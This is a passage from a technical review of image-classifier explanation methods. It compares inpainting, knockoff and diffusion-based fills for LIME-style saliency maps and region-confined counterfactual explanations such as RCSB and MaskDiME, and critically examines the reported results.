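The scores are far lower than in 2020, when LIME scored 0.119 on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean the maps improved. Agarwal and Nguyen chose one threshold per method on separate images. Lindl and colleagues tried 20 thresholds on every image and kept the lowest score, so each map had 20 chances to produce a good box. All three methods had the same advantage, but the procedure doesn't show which maps work at only one threshold.

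In Chaves's larger test, on 500 correctly classified images, using an inpainter had little benefit. LIME had a slightly better median deletion score with DeepGIN as the fill than with mean color. Replacing each method's top five superpixels with its own fill lowered the class probability by similar amounts.

The inpainter looked much better on 12 photographs that Chaves had selected because default LIME failed on them. Judged by eye, the explanations with DeepGIN were good for all 12. But a plain color taken from the neighboring superpixels worked for 11, failing only on the bandage, so much of what the inpainter fixed was a bad choice of color.

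Across the 500 images, default LIME and the DeepGIN version typically shared about three of their five most important superpixels, far more than chance would produce. Switching from the default fill to the neighbors' color changed the top five about as much as switching to the inpainter did. Some of the difference must come from LIME's random sampling, since two runs with the same fill can disagree.

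### Why the stability results conflict

In 2020, LIME-G gave more consistent maps than LIME when the random samples changed, but in 2026 LIME was more consistent. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured agreement between the runs with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. The difference between LIME and LILI is small but probably real, as the standard errors are only about 0.01.

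For a fixed number of runs, W converts directly into the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which was one of the measures used in 2020. The table uses the converted values for 2026 and the 50-superpixel ImageNet results for 2020.

| | Agarwal and Nguyen | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fill | Gray | Mean color of each superpixel |
| Superpixels | Blocky | Ragged |
| Copies per run | 500 | 1,000 by default |
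| Widening for inpainters | None | 5 pixels |
| What was ranked | All pixels | Ten most important superpixels |
| LIME | 0.573 | 0.877 |
| LIME-G | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| LILI | Not tested | 0.836 |

LIME-G has nearly the same value in both columns, while LIME's is much higher in 2026. The rankings in the two columns are of different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the order reversed mainly because plain LIME became more stable. Filling with the mean color is a likely reason, since it probably pushes the class probability close to zero in fewer copies than gray does. Doubling the number of copies should also have helped LIME, but it should have helped LIME-G too.

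Lindl and colleagues offer two explanations for the inpainters' lower stability. The first is that an inpainter's fill for a superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas the mean-color fill is always the same. A linear model can't represent this dependence, so it adds noise to the weights. The second is that the widened masks overlap. Running LILI without widening would separate the two explanations, but they tested stability only with masks widened by 5 pixels. The dependence on other superpixels was also present in 2020, when LIME-G did better, so it could explain the reversal only in combination with the change of plain fill.

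Ademi and colleagues' results fit this account. In their tests on faces, mean color gave the most stable explanations, followed by blur. Gray, diffusion inpainting and two other generative fills were clearly less stable, and black was the least stable. But they measured stability by the distance between the explanations' weights. A mild fill such as mean color may produce smaller weights, which would lie closer together even if the rankings varied just as much. Kendall's W avoids this problem because it uses only ranks.

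### Other generative fills in sampling methods

POMELO, by Ademi and colleagues, generates altered versions of the entire image rather than filling a hole as LILI does. It uses either a diffusion model or a normalizing flow, a network that converts images into codes and back without loss. LIME's linear model then receives a number for each segment that reflects how much the segment changed. Ademi and colleagues used diffusion inpainting as a comparison.

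The task was to classify celebrities' hair color. POMELO's explanations overlapped more with human-drawn outlines of the hair than explanations from plain fills did, especially with the flow. POMELO's drawback is the opposite of inpainting's tendency to hide evidence it can restore. If everyone with blond hair had blue eyes, the generator would change both together, and the map would highlight the eyes even if the classifier didn't use them. Ademi and colleagues consider the highlighted eyes useful for finding spurious correlations in the data, which is reasonable as long as the reader doesn't assume the map describes only the classifier.

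The 2026 comparison also scored the maps by deleting and inserting pixels with five fills. Maps generally did best when the scoring used the same fill that had produced them, so a win under a single scoring fill is weak evidence that a map is better. The pattern is not universal, since in 2020 LIME-G's maps beat gray-based maps even when the scoring used gray.

*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) replaces the usual fills with adversarially generated samples in LIME, RISE, SHAP (which averages a region's effect over many combinations of other regions) and SOBOL (which normally uses blur). An inpainter instead tries to continue the visible scene.

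Better segmentation might reduce the leak. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's segmentation with Segment Anything, a large model that outlines whole objects and their parts, but kept a plain fill. Chaves had suggested combining object-level segments with an inpainter, because inpainters remove complete objects more cleanly than fragments. For LILI, such segments would also make it less likely that half of an object stays visible.

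### The cost of filling a thousand copies

On one graphics processor, an explanation took 4.4 seconds with LIME, 8.7 with LIME-G and 12.1 with LILI. Widening the masks added less than half a second. At 1,000 copies per explanation, LaMa therefore takes about 8 milliseconds per copy, which is fast enough for occasional use. Chaves's earlier version took six minutes with DeepGIN and one minute with plain fills.

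In the 12 seconds that LILI needs, plain LIME could process about 2.7 times as many copies, which would make its maps even more stable.

Inpainting takes longer for methods that need more copies. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), RISE needs about 8,000 passes through the classifier for one explanation. At the speeds above, filling 8,000 copies would add about 34 seconds with DeepFill and a minute with LaMa. Diffusion is slower. Ademi and colleagues' diffusion model took about 35 seconds to generate 1,000 images, compared with 5 seconds for the flow and 2 for plain fills. A 299 × 299 photograph has roughly 22 times as many pixels as their images.

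## Digits and synthetic birds: tests where the answer is partly known

Most of the experiments so far used photographs, for which nobody knows the right saliency map. With simpler images, researchers know at least part of what a map should mark. For example, closing the two gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8. A map that explains why a classifier labels the image a 3 rather than an 8 should therefore mark those gaps.

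Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, used such digits to test an objection to realistic fills. Heuristic fills cause false positives, pixels that seem important only because the fill confuses the classifier. Inpainters cause fewer of these, but Popescu and colleagues argue that inpainters cause more false negatives. These are pixels the classifier relies on that seem unimportant because the inpainter restores them, as it did the goose's head. They call this over-regularization.

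Popescu and colleagues accept the effect for pixels that merely repeat what their neighbors show, but worry that a strong inpainter also hides pixels that are only partly predictable.

### Knockoffs as a fill

Their alternative comes from statistics, where Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015. Knockoffs are synthetic stand-ins for the variables in a dataset, used to find out which variables matter. Suppose a researcher has 100 measurements per patient and wants to know which ones predict a disease. She makes a knockoff of each measurement and fits a regression to all 200. If a knockoff gets a larger coefficient than the measurement it stands in for, that measurement probably isn't useful.

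Knockoffs X̃ of the variables X must meet two conditions:

- Exchangeability: swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of (X, X̃) unchanged.
- No new information: X̃ ⊥ Y | X, meaning that the knockoffs add nothing about the outcome Y to what X already provides. This holds automatically if nobody uses Y to make them.

For images, exchangeability means that a mixture of original and knockoff pixels should look like real data. An exact copy of the original would meet both conditions but be useless as a fill, so a good knockoff must also be as unrelated to the original as possible.

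The statistical guarantees don't fully carry over to saliency maps. Exchangeability applies to sets of pixels chosen without looking at the images, but a mask search chooses pixels based on their values in the original image and its knockoff, so it can still find mixtures that no real digit resembles. The search also skips the comparison of coefficients that limits false discoveries in the original knockoff method.

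Popescu and colleagues made their knockoffs with a VAE. They set one pixel to zero, passed the image through the VAE, and kept the decoded value for that pixel. They then repeated this for each remaining pixel, starting each time from the image as altered so far.

The length of the VAE's code affects how much the knockoff differs from the original. A VAE with a 16-number code overfitted, so the researchers used one with a 5-number code. Its knockoffs were usually either typical examples of the same digit or different digits with complementary shapes.

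Suppose the knockoff for a 3 is an 8. The two digits have similar strokes on the right, so replacing pixels there changes little. On the left, the knockoff's pixels close the gaps and turn the 3 into an 8. A preservation search therefore has to keep the gaps, although they contain only blank background. The resulting map explains only why the image is a 3 rather than an 8, and a different knockoff could give a different map.

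### Results on 2,966 digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digit images. Popescu and colleagues ran the FIDO optimizer on 2,966 digits that a ResNet-18 classifier had labeled correctly, and compared three fills. The first, the background fill, sets pixels to zero. This erases strokes but leaves blank pixels unchanged, so it can't show that a gap matters. The second was a VAE inpainter trained to restore missing 7 × 7 squares, and the third was the knockoff.

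The table shows the saliency metric (lower is better) at different thresholds.

| Objective and threshold | Background | VAE | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation, 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | −0.418 |
| Preservation, 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
| Preservation, 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |
| Deletion, 0.5 | −0.349 | −0.374 | −0.398 |
| Deletion, 0.6 | −0.150 | −0.354 | −0.383 |

Knockoffs have the best score in every row except the first, where the VAE is slightly ahead. Their scores under preservation also change much less with the threshold. But the VAE's best score in the table is better than the knockoffs' best, so tuning the threshold for each fill would have put the VAE first.

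The results for individual digits are even less favorable to knockoffs. Almost all of their lead under preservation at a threshold of 0.5 comes from the digits 0, 3 and 8. For 3s, knockoffs scored −0.340, while the VAE's 0.739 was worse than the background fill's −0.210. The VAE did better on the other seven digits, with an unweighted average of about −0.60, compared with −0.48 for knockoffs.

Popescu and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the shapes of the digits. The knockoff of a 0, 3 or 8 is usually one of the same three, so the strokes that differ lie within the outline of the original and the salient box stays small. The knockoffs of other digits tend to have strokes that extend outside the original, which makes the box larger. If so, the metric partly measures how well the two digits overlap, and we can learn little from the average about which fill finds the right evidence.

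Under preservation at a threshold of 0.5, the paper reports localization accuracy of 99.9% for the background fill, 99.3% for the VAE and 98.5% for knockoffs. These scores can't reveal the false negatives at issue. A map that marks only a few pixels at the ends of a digit's strokes could miss everything in between and still count as correct, because the bounding box around those pixels would enclose the whole digit.

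To save time, Popescu and colleagues also made only one knockoff per digit and used it throughout the search, while the VAE filled the missing pixels anew at every step. They think this may be why the knockoff maps were more consistent between the two objectives. Running the search with a single fixed VAE fill, or with many knockoffs, would have separated the effect of refilling from the effect of the kind of fill.

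As printed, the paper's preservation formula rewards a low class score and its deletion formula rewards a high one, which is backwards. This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the rows labeled "preservation" are deletion results, for which theory predicts the opposite effect on mask size.

### Three against eight, five against six

Popescu and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to tell 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s. Adding or removing strokes on the left turns one digit in each pair into the other, so the pixels that should change are known in advance.

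On 3s and 8s, the preservation maps differed between fills as the objection predicts. The background-fill maps covered much of the digit. The VAE maps often marked only a few pixels at the ends or curves of the strokes, while the knockoff maps usually marked the whole area that had to change and little else. The deletion maps covered large parts of the digit with all three fills.

Knockoffs failed when they showed the same digit as the original. If the knockoff of a 3 is another 3, replacing the left side doesn't close the gaps, so the search is unlikely to mark them. This seems to have happened more often with 5s and 6s. For those digits, the VAE maps marked compact regions where changes would turn one digit into the other. The knockoff maps marked similar regions but also artifacts near the top of the digit, and some were much noisier than the VAE maps.

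The paper concludes that generative fills increase false negatives, but it bases this on visual inspection of example maps. Popescu and colleagues didn't count the missed pixels, though they could have outlined the strokes that had to change and measured how much of them each map covered. The examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does or whether knockoffs reduce it overall.

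Even a count would have a limitation, because the classifier may not use every difference between two digits. A network needs only one of the gaps to tell a 3 from an 8. A VAE map that marks a few pixels may therefore be correct about the classifier, while a knockoff map that marks both gaps may include one the classifier doesn't use. Closing one gap at a time and checking the prediction would help show which gaps matter to the classifier.

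Better evidence supports the premise that inpainters restore what they should remove. In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) compared six inpainters on photographs with parts of objects masked out. They rejected LaMa and ZITS because both painted the missing parts back.

Knockoffs may not be a practical remedy for photographs. Popescu and colleagues haven't tested them on photographs and say that methods for generating image knockoffs need more study first. Their own method needs one pass through the VAE per pixel, or 784 passes for an MNIST digit and 50,176 for a 224 × 224 photograph. A five-number code also couldn't describe most photographs.

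### Birds with removable parts

Rendered images allow a more direct test, because the computer can redraw the same scene without one of its parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset of cartoon-like birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. These parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as the species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

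Removing a beak from a photograph leaves a hole that must be filled. In FunnyBirds, the program renders the bird again without the beak, showing the body and background behind it. To make the classifier familiar with such birds, Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts from each bird in half of the training images. If several species have all the remaining parts, the correct answer is an equal split among them.

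The importance of each part is then the drop in the class score after its true removal. To test a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's values on each part and compare the resulting ranking of parts with the ranking by score drop. They rescale the average rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship.

The synthetic bird tests covered 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method, none of which used an inpainter. RISE, which averages many random masks, scored 0.56 on ResNet-50, 0.73 on VGG16 and 0.79 on a vision transformer, equivalent to correlations of 0.12, 0.46 and 0.58. No other method scored above 0.76 on any classifier, so the maps were only moderately good at ranking the parts.

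They were often better at identifying which parts mattered at all. Keeping only the parts that LIME marked as important left the prediction unchanged for 88% to 96% of the birds, depending on the classifier, and removing those parts changed it for 90% to 96%. LIME has no score for ranking because Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map, although its linear model gives each superpixel a weight.

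FunnyBirds could also show whether an inpainter removes the masked part. A researcher would mask the beak, fill the hole with the inpainter, and compare the class score with the score for the same bird rendered without a beak. A higher score after inpainting would suggest that the inpainter had restored the beak, and a lower score would suggest that it had damaged the image. The background contains no information about the species, so if the classifier ignores the background, any explanation map that marks it would contain a false positive.

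However, the benchmark is weak for this purpose because the parts are highly redundant. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, the other four parts identify the species about 86% of the time without the tail and 96% of the time without the eyes. In those cases, an ideal classifier would be equally sure whether the part was truly removed or a perfect inpainter had restored it. Training on incomplete birds also encourages real classifiers to rely on the remaining parts when one is missing.

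A stricter test would need a classifier known to rely on one part that an inpainter can guess from the others. If the classifier used only the tail, and each tail nearly always came with the same beak, actually removing the tail would lower the score sharply, while an inpainter could restore the tail from the beak and keep the score high. The gap between the two scores would measure the false negative that Popescu and colleagues looked for by eye.

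No published study appears to have compared a generative inpainter with true removal on FunnyBirds. The closest comparison is a side result in *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a paper about how a classifier's response develops as an image is gradually revealed. It compares the effects of true part removal with those of two replacements, background texture and Telea inpainting. Telea's algorithm extends the surrounding colors into the hole by a fixed rule, so it counts as a heuristic fill here even though it is called inpainting.

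The average rank correlation between true removal and the two replacements was only 0.324. This measure of true removal ignores whether the score rose or fell, but that can't explain most of the mismatch. For VGG16 and the vision transformer, ignoring the direction hardly changed the ranking of the parts, yet their correlations with the replacements were even lower, at 0.306 and 0.277. This is good evidence that the ranking of parts can be very different when they are filled in rather than truly removed. The result doesn't show how a GAN or diffusion model would do. The paper also doesn't report the two replacements separately, so we can't tell which was worse.

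The dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) could help with part of the problem. It places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so any importance a map assigns to the background is an error. An inpainter couldn't infer a fully hidden shape from such a background, but it could complete a half-hidden circle. Varying how much of the shape is hidden would show when the inpainter begins to restore it.

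*ObjectDrop* (2024) describes 2,500 pairs of real photographs taken before and after someone physically removed an object, with the camera and lighting kept almost unchanged. The pairs were meant for training an image editor, but comparing a classifier's output on the second photograph with its output on an inpainted version of the first would test the inpainter directly. Because the pairs involve whole objects, they could show whether an inpainter removes a dog cleanly, but not whether it redraws the dog's face when only the face is hidden.

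## Diffusion inpainting confined to a region

Unlike DeepFill and LaMa, a diffusion model fills a hole in many small steps, so the user can guide the fill toward chosen content as it forms. Researchers have mostly used diffusion models to repaint one region of an image until the classifier's prediction changes.

### How a diffusion model fills a hole

During training, the model sees photographs x with random noise ε mixed in:

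x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when the image is practically pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise in x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of a few hundred steps.

This produces a whole new picture, so an inpainter has to tie it to the visible part of the photograph. RePaint does so without any retraining. After every step, it discards what the model painted over the visible pixels and puts the original pixels back, with enough noise to match the current step:

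x_{t−1} = z·(noisy original) + (1 − z)·(model's output)

By the last step the noise is gone, and the visible pixels are exactly the originals.

On its own, this gives fills that match the surroundings in texture but not in meaning. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with matching fur that made no sense as part of the dog. The noisy original pixels don't depend on what the model has just painted, and the later steps change the image too little to repair the mismatch. RePaint therefore adds noise to the combined image, which returns it to an earlier stage, and then denoises it again. The final version uses 250 steps, jumps back 10 at a time, and repeats each stretch 10 times.

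The diffusion model never trains on holes, so their shape matters less. When the hole was every second row of an ImageNet photograph, people judged LaMa's fill more realistic than RePaint's only 9.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for ordinary wide holes. Diffusion inpainting could therefore help mask optimizers, which try scattered holes that DeepFill never saw in training.

Another test kept only the central 64 × 64 pixels of a 256 × 256 photograph, about 6% of its area, much as a preservation search might. People preferred LaMa's result to RePaint's only 20.3% of the time, although LaMa's fills were closer to the original photographs on a learned similarity measure. Lugmayr and colleagues explain that RePaint often paints a different plausible scene. This is a drawback when restoring a photograph, but it helps in estimating p(c | v), which is an average over plausible contents.

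The other approach is to train the model on images with holes. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, has an inpainting version trained this way, which takes an image, a mask and a text prompt. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use it to grade saliency maps in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They report that it handles isolated missing pixels badly, so they first group the pixels into patches.

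Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, so decoding can slightly alter the part that should stay fixed. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) retunes the decoder for each photograph to limit these changes.

### Neutral and steered fills

A neutral fill depends only on the visible part of the image. It is a sample from p(h | v), the distribution of plausible hidden contents, and every inpainter in the earlier experiments aimed at something like it. A steered fill is also pushed toward a target class y, either by a text prompt or by the classifier's own gradient. With gradients, each denoising step follows the sum

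∇ log p(x_t) + s·∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term keeps the picture realistic, the second raises the probability of the target class, and s sets the strength of the second term. In theory, adding the second term changes the distribution of fills from p(h | v) to one proportional to p(h | v)·p(y | v, h)^s.

Strong steering can make very unlikely content almost certain to appear. Suppose the head of a goose is hidden, and a neutral inpainter would paint a swan's head once in a thousand fills. The classifier gives "swan" a probability of 0.9 with the swan's head and 0.01 with any other content. About 8% of the steered fills would have a swan's head at strength s = 1, rising to 99.9% at s = 3.

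Neutral fills test whether the region was needed. If the score stays high on average when the inpainter replaces the region, the rest of the image was enough. Steered fills test whether changing the region alone can flip the prediction, and one successful fill shows that it can. An image edited to flip a prediction is called a counterfactual explanation.

The two tests can easily give different results. A neutral fill of the goose's head barely lowers the score, because the body implies a head, but a swan's head in the same place might flip the prediction. A patch of empty water isn't needed for the prediction, yet a large swan painted there might also flip it. Conversely, hiding the whole goose removes the evidence for "goose", but if the target is "cathedral", the hole may be too small for a convincing cathedral.

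If a realistic fill of the region flips the class, then in Gorji and Rubin's terms the pixels outside the region are not a sufficient reason for the original prediction, because they don't guarantee it. They may still be enough to keep that prediction under nearly every fill that a neutral inpainter would produce.

### Why the edit should stay in one place

Most diffusion counterfactuals change the whole picture. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier labeled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Nobody could tell which change mattered, and a viewer would probably credit whichever one they already suspected.

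Confined inpainting changes only the pixels inside a region chosen beforehand. For the jay, one counterfactual changed only the head and another changed only the body, and both flipped the prediction. Each flip must therefore come from something inside its region. This is an improvement, but a new head can differ from the old one in color, shape and texture at once, and the flip doesn't show which difference caused it.

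The method, called RCSB, uses a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that learns to go directly from one kind of image to another. Here it learned from pairs of complete and masked photographs. An ordinary diffusion model starts with noise everywhere, so in the early steps the classifier has nothing to recognize. The bridge starts with noise only in the hole:

x₁ = z·x + (1 − z)·noise

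The classifier therefore has the real surroundings to work with from the beginning, which makes its gradients more useful. Each step works as follows:

1. The bridge estimates the finished image x̂ from the current one, x_n.
2. The classifier scores x̂, and its gradient shows how to change x_n to raise the target class.
3. The method smooths this gradient over successive steps and divides it by the size of the first one, giving g.
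4. The next image is μ·x̂ + (1 − μ)·(x_n + s·g).

The weight μ grows over the run and reaches 1 at the last step, where the classifier's push falls to zero and the result is the bridge's estimate. Sobieski and colleagues wanted the classifier's influence to fade so that the last steps would not add adversarial noise. Scoring x̂ instead of the noisy x_n also helps, because a classifier trained on clean photographs gives poor gradients on noisy ones.

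However, RCSB usually starts partway along the path, at a point τ, rather than from an empty region, to keep more of the original. In the main ImageNet experiments τ is 0.6, so by the paper's formula the region starts as 40% original content and 60% noise. The fill is therefore partly an edit of the original pixels, whereas the inpainters in FIDO and LIME-G never receive the hidden pixels. Using the original content helps keep the change small, but it makes the fill even less suitable for testing whether the region was needed.

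Sobieski and colleagues also avoided using Stable Diffusion as the generator. It was trained on about 5 billion images, while an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million, so it might flip a prediction with features that the classifier could not have learned. They instead used a bridge trained on ImageNet.

### Choosing the region

The automatic version of RCSB takes the region from a saliency map, by default one made with integrated gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Keeping only the highest pixels would give scattered dots, so the method divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute saliency values in each, and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, cells of 16 × 16 pixels and a share of 5% selected the head.

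The region can also come from a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, or from a user who draws it with a digital brush. In examples with hand-drawn regions, the prediction for a cat changed to "tiger" when RCSB repainted only the paws, and also when it repainted only the snout. In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini changed the label, even though the other cucumber stayed the same.

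### Flip rates on ImageNet

The main experiments used three pairs of similar classes: zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian and Persian cats. For each pair, Sobieski and colleagues took about 2,000 training images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and tried to turn each into the other class. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate (the share of images that reached the target class), then the FID between the edited and original images. A lower FID means more realistic images. The last three rows replace the bridge with other diffusion inpainters but use the same kind of steering and saliency-based regions.

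| Region or inpainter | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, 10% of image | 94.7%, 8.0 | 100%, 17.2 | 100%, 23.0 |
| Saliency map, 20% | 97.4%, 9.5 | 99.9%, 23.4 | 100%, 31.3 |
| Saliency map, 30% | 99.7%, 13.0 | 100%, 30.2 | 100%, 41.1 |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9%, 32.8 | 99.4%, 37.2 | 99.2%, 52.0 |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6%, 6.7 | 96.6%, 9.0 | 96.9%, 12.4 |
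| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2%, 7.8 | 99.6%, 11.6 | 99.3%, 17.7 |
| RePaint | 99.3%, 63.8 | 99.0%, 129.3 | 99.5%, 148.7 |
| MCG | 96.0%, 43.2 | 100%, 76.6 | 99.9%, 93.7 |
| DDRM | 99.6%, 42.5 | 100%, 60.5 | 100%, 59.2 |

DVCE, an earlier method that edits the whole image, flipped 57.8% of the zebra and sorrel images with an FID of 33.1. RCSB did much better on both measures while editing only a tenth of each image. Its FID is lower partly because the other 90% of each image is still the original photograph. The paper also reports a split FID, which compares edits with photographs other than their own originals. On this measure, RCSB's lead shrinks from about four times to under three (16.2 against 43.9), so most of the lead seems to be real.

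Larger regions gave more flips and less realistic images. The 10% setting used twice the steering strength of the other two, which probably hides some of the effect of region size on the flip rate.

The other inpainters flipped predictions about as often as the bridge did, but their images were much less realistic. Sobieski and colleagues limited each method to 24 GPU-hours per pair of classes, and RePaint finished only about 400 images and MCG about 800. FID tends to be higher for small samples, so RePaint's scores look worse than they should. DDRM finished the full 2,000 images, so its comparison with the bridge doesn't have this problem, and the bridge still scored clearly better.

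Sobieski and colleagues included the rows for random shapes to imitate users who draw their own regions, and they present the high flip rates as a sign of versatility. But these shapes had nothing to do with the classifier or the animal, and repainting them still flipped 88% to 97% of the predictions at the smaller size. Many probably overlapped the animal by chance, since ImageNet objects tend to be large and central. Still, if repainting a random region usually flips the prediction, a flip inside a chosen region is weak evidence that the region is especially important to the classifier.

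Choosing the region carefully reduced failures. With the same fill settings, 12.4% of the zebra and sorrel images failed to flip when the filled regions were random shapes, compared with 2.6% when they were chosen using integrated gradients. Part of this gap may come from size, because the random shapes covered 10% to 20% of the image and the integrated gradients regions covered 20%.

### What the attribution method changed

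Sobieski and colleagues repeated the zebra and sorrel test with 11 ways of producing the saliency map, keeping the region at 20% of the image. The table lists seven of them and the random shapes, which used the same steering strength and starting point.

| Source of the region | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 98.4% | 15.2 |
| DeepLift | 97.9% | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 9.5 |
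| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 93.6% | 7.5 |
| LIME | 88.4% | 12.9 |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% | 6.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.1% | 14.1 |
| Occlusion | 86.0% | 13.9 |

The paper uses integrated gradients as the default because it gives the most balanced results. Together, the two sets of tests show that regions from occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME flipped no more reliably than random shapes that were mostly smaller, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. The standard error is under one point for each rate, so the differences among these four may be due to chance.

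Flip rates are a poor way to decide which saliency map best describes the original prediction. Occlusion and LIME are meant to find evidence that supports "zebra", and the best place to paint a sorrel may be somewhere else, so a low flip rate doesn't mean that an occlusion map is wrong. The test also favors maps based on pixel gradients, because the steering uses gradients too. The plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change moves the classifier's score most, had the highest flip rate of all 11 maps.

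### MaskDiME: a region that moves

A fixed region can be awkward when the edit changes an object's shape, as when a closed mouth becomes a smile. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, choose the region again at every denoising step. Their method builds on DiME, the first diffusion method for counterfactuals, and needs no new training. It adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200, so it also begins with some of the original content, and then works backward:

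1. It computes the classifier's gradient on its current estimate of the clean image and selects the pixels with the largest values, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks.
2. It widens the selection slightly, denoises with steering inside it, and restores the suitably noisy original everywhere else, as RePaint does.
3. It makes a new estimate of the clean image in a single jump.
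4. It keeps that estimate only at the strongest half of the selected pixels (a quarter for one set of faces) and uses the original photograph elsewhere. The next gradient comes from this mixture.

As the image approaches the target class, the classifier's gradient weakens and the penalties for straying from the original outweigh it. The smaller second selection keeps more of the original in the mixture, which keeps the gradient strong.

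Every step restores the original outside the current selection, so the final image can differ from the photograph only inside the last selection. That area can be much larger than 10% of the image. If the widening turns each pixel into a 5 × 5 block, 10% of the pixels scattered at random would grow to cover 93% of the image. Real gradients cluster, so the true figure should be lower, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on ImageNet are noisy and can misplace the mask.

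On 1,000 face photographs, MaskDiME ran more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, a later, faster version of DiME. It was also faster than RCSB and used about a tenth of the memory. DiME runs a second chain of denoising steps inside every step to get a clean image for the classifier. MaskDiME replaces that chain with a single jump.

On the faces, MaskDiME flipped every prediction about smiling, with an FID of 0.71. RCSB flipped 99.8% with an FID of 2.98. On ImageNet the order of realism was reversed:

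| Class pair | MaskDiME | RCSB, 10% region |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 99.7%, 32.5 | 94.7%, 8.0 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 100%, 37.4 | 100%, 17.2 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 100%, 36.2 | 100%, 23.0 |

Guo and colleagues attribute their higher FID to the difficulty of handling many classes, but RCSB was tested on the same classes. Their comparison also uses only RCSB's smallest region. With a 30% region, RCSB matches MaskDiME's 99.7% on zebras and sorrels, and its FID of 13.0 is still less than half of MaskDiME's. MaskDiME also tries up to three steering weights for each image, which raises its chance of a flip. It improves much more clearly on its own predecessors, since DiME flipped none of the ImageNet images and FastDiME at most 20%.

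An experiment on smiles separates the effect of the mask from that of the steering. With strong steering and no mask, every prediction flipped and the FID was 15.94. With a fixed mask, 99.7% of predictions flipped and the FID fell to 4.21. With the moving mask, every prediction flipped and the FID was 0.71. Masking made the images far more realistic but hardly affected how many predictions flipped.

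Guo and colleagues also point out that MaskDiME's edits agree with the classifier's saliency map, which they compute with a gradient method. The masks come from gradients too, so this agreement is nearly guaranteed and adds little evidence. Because the mask moves to wherever the prediction is easiest to change, a user can't test the head and the body separately, as they can with RCSB.

Luu and colleagues take a fixed region from a saliency map and guide the diffusion model with both a text prompt and the classifier's gradient, so part of the guidance comes from a description of the target class that is independent of the classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) confines edits with a gradient-based mask but builds the classifier into the generator. This avoids the problem with noisy images, though the explanation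 then applies to the built-in classifier rather than one already in use.

### What a flip can show

A strong generator can paint a new object in almost any large masked region. Cohen and colleagues limit their fills to half of the image because larger fills often reach the target class "by simply adding another object". The random shapes suggest that a much smaller fill can flip the prediction between similar classes.

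The content the generator painted therefore matters more than the flip. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, RCSB changed the prediction from "guacamole" to "cabbage" by filling the guacamole bowl with cabbage. This confirms that the classifier recognizes cabbage, which its accuracy already showed, but gives little evidence of how it recognized guacamole. In another, RCSB changed "lemon" to "orange" by making the lemons more orange. That edit is more informative because the objects stayed in place and the change seems to be in color.

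*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects to using one black box to explain another. When a generated image flips the prediction, the change may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of plausible images, or side effects of the search, and the image alone doesn't show which. The paper's method uses no generator and instead shifts the pixel values in a chosen region toward those of a similar image from the target class until the prediction changes.

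This removes the generator's influence, but the results may not look natural, so the out-of-distribution problem returns. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose changes that should not affect a diagnosis but do. An unrealistic image that flips the diagnosis is useful for that purpose, but less useful for learning how the classifier treats ordinary images.

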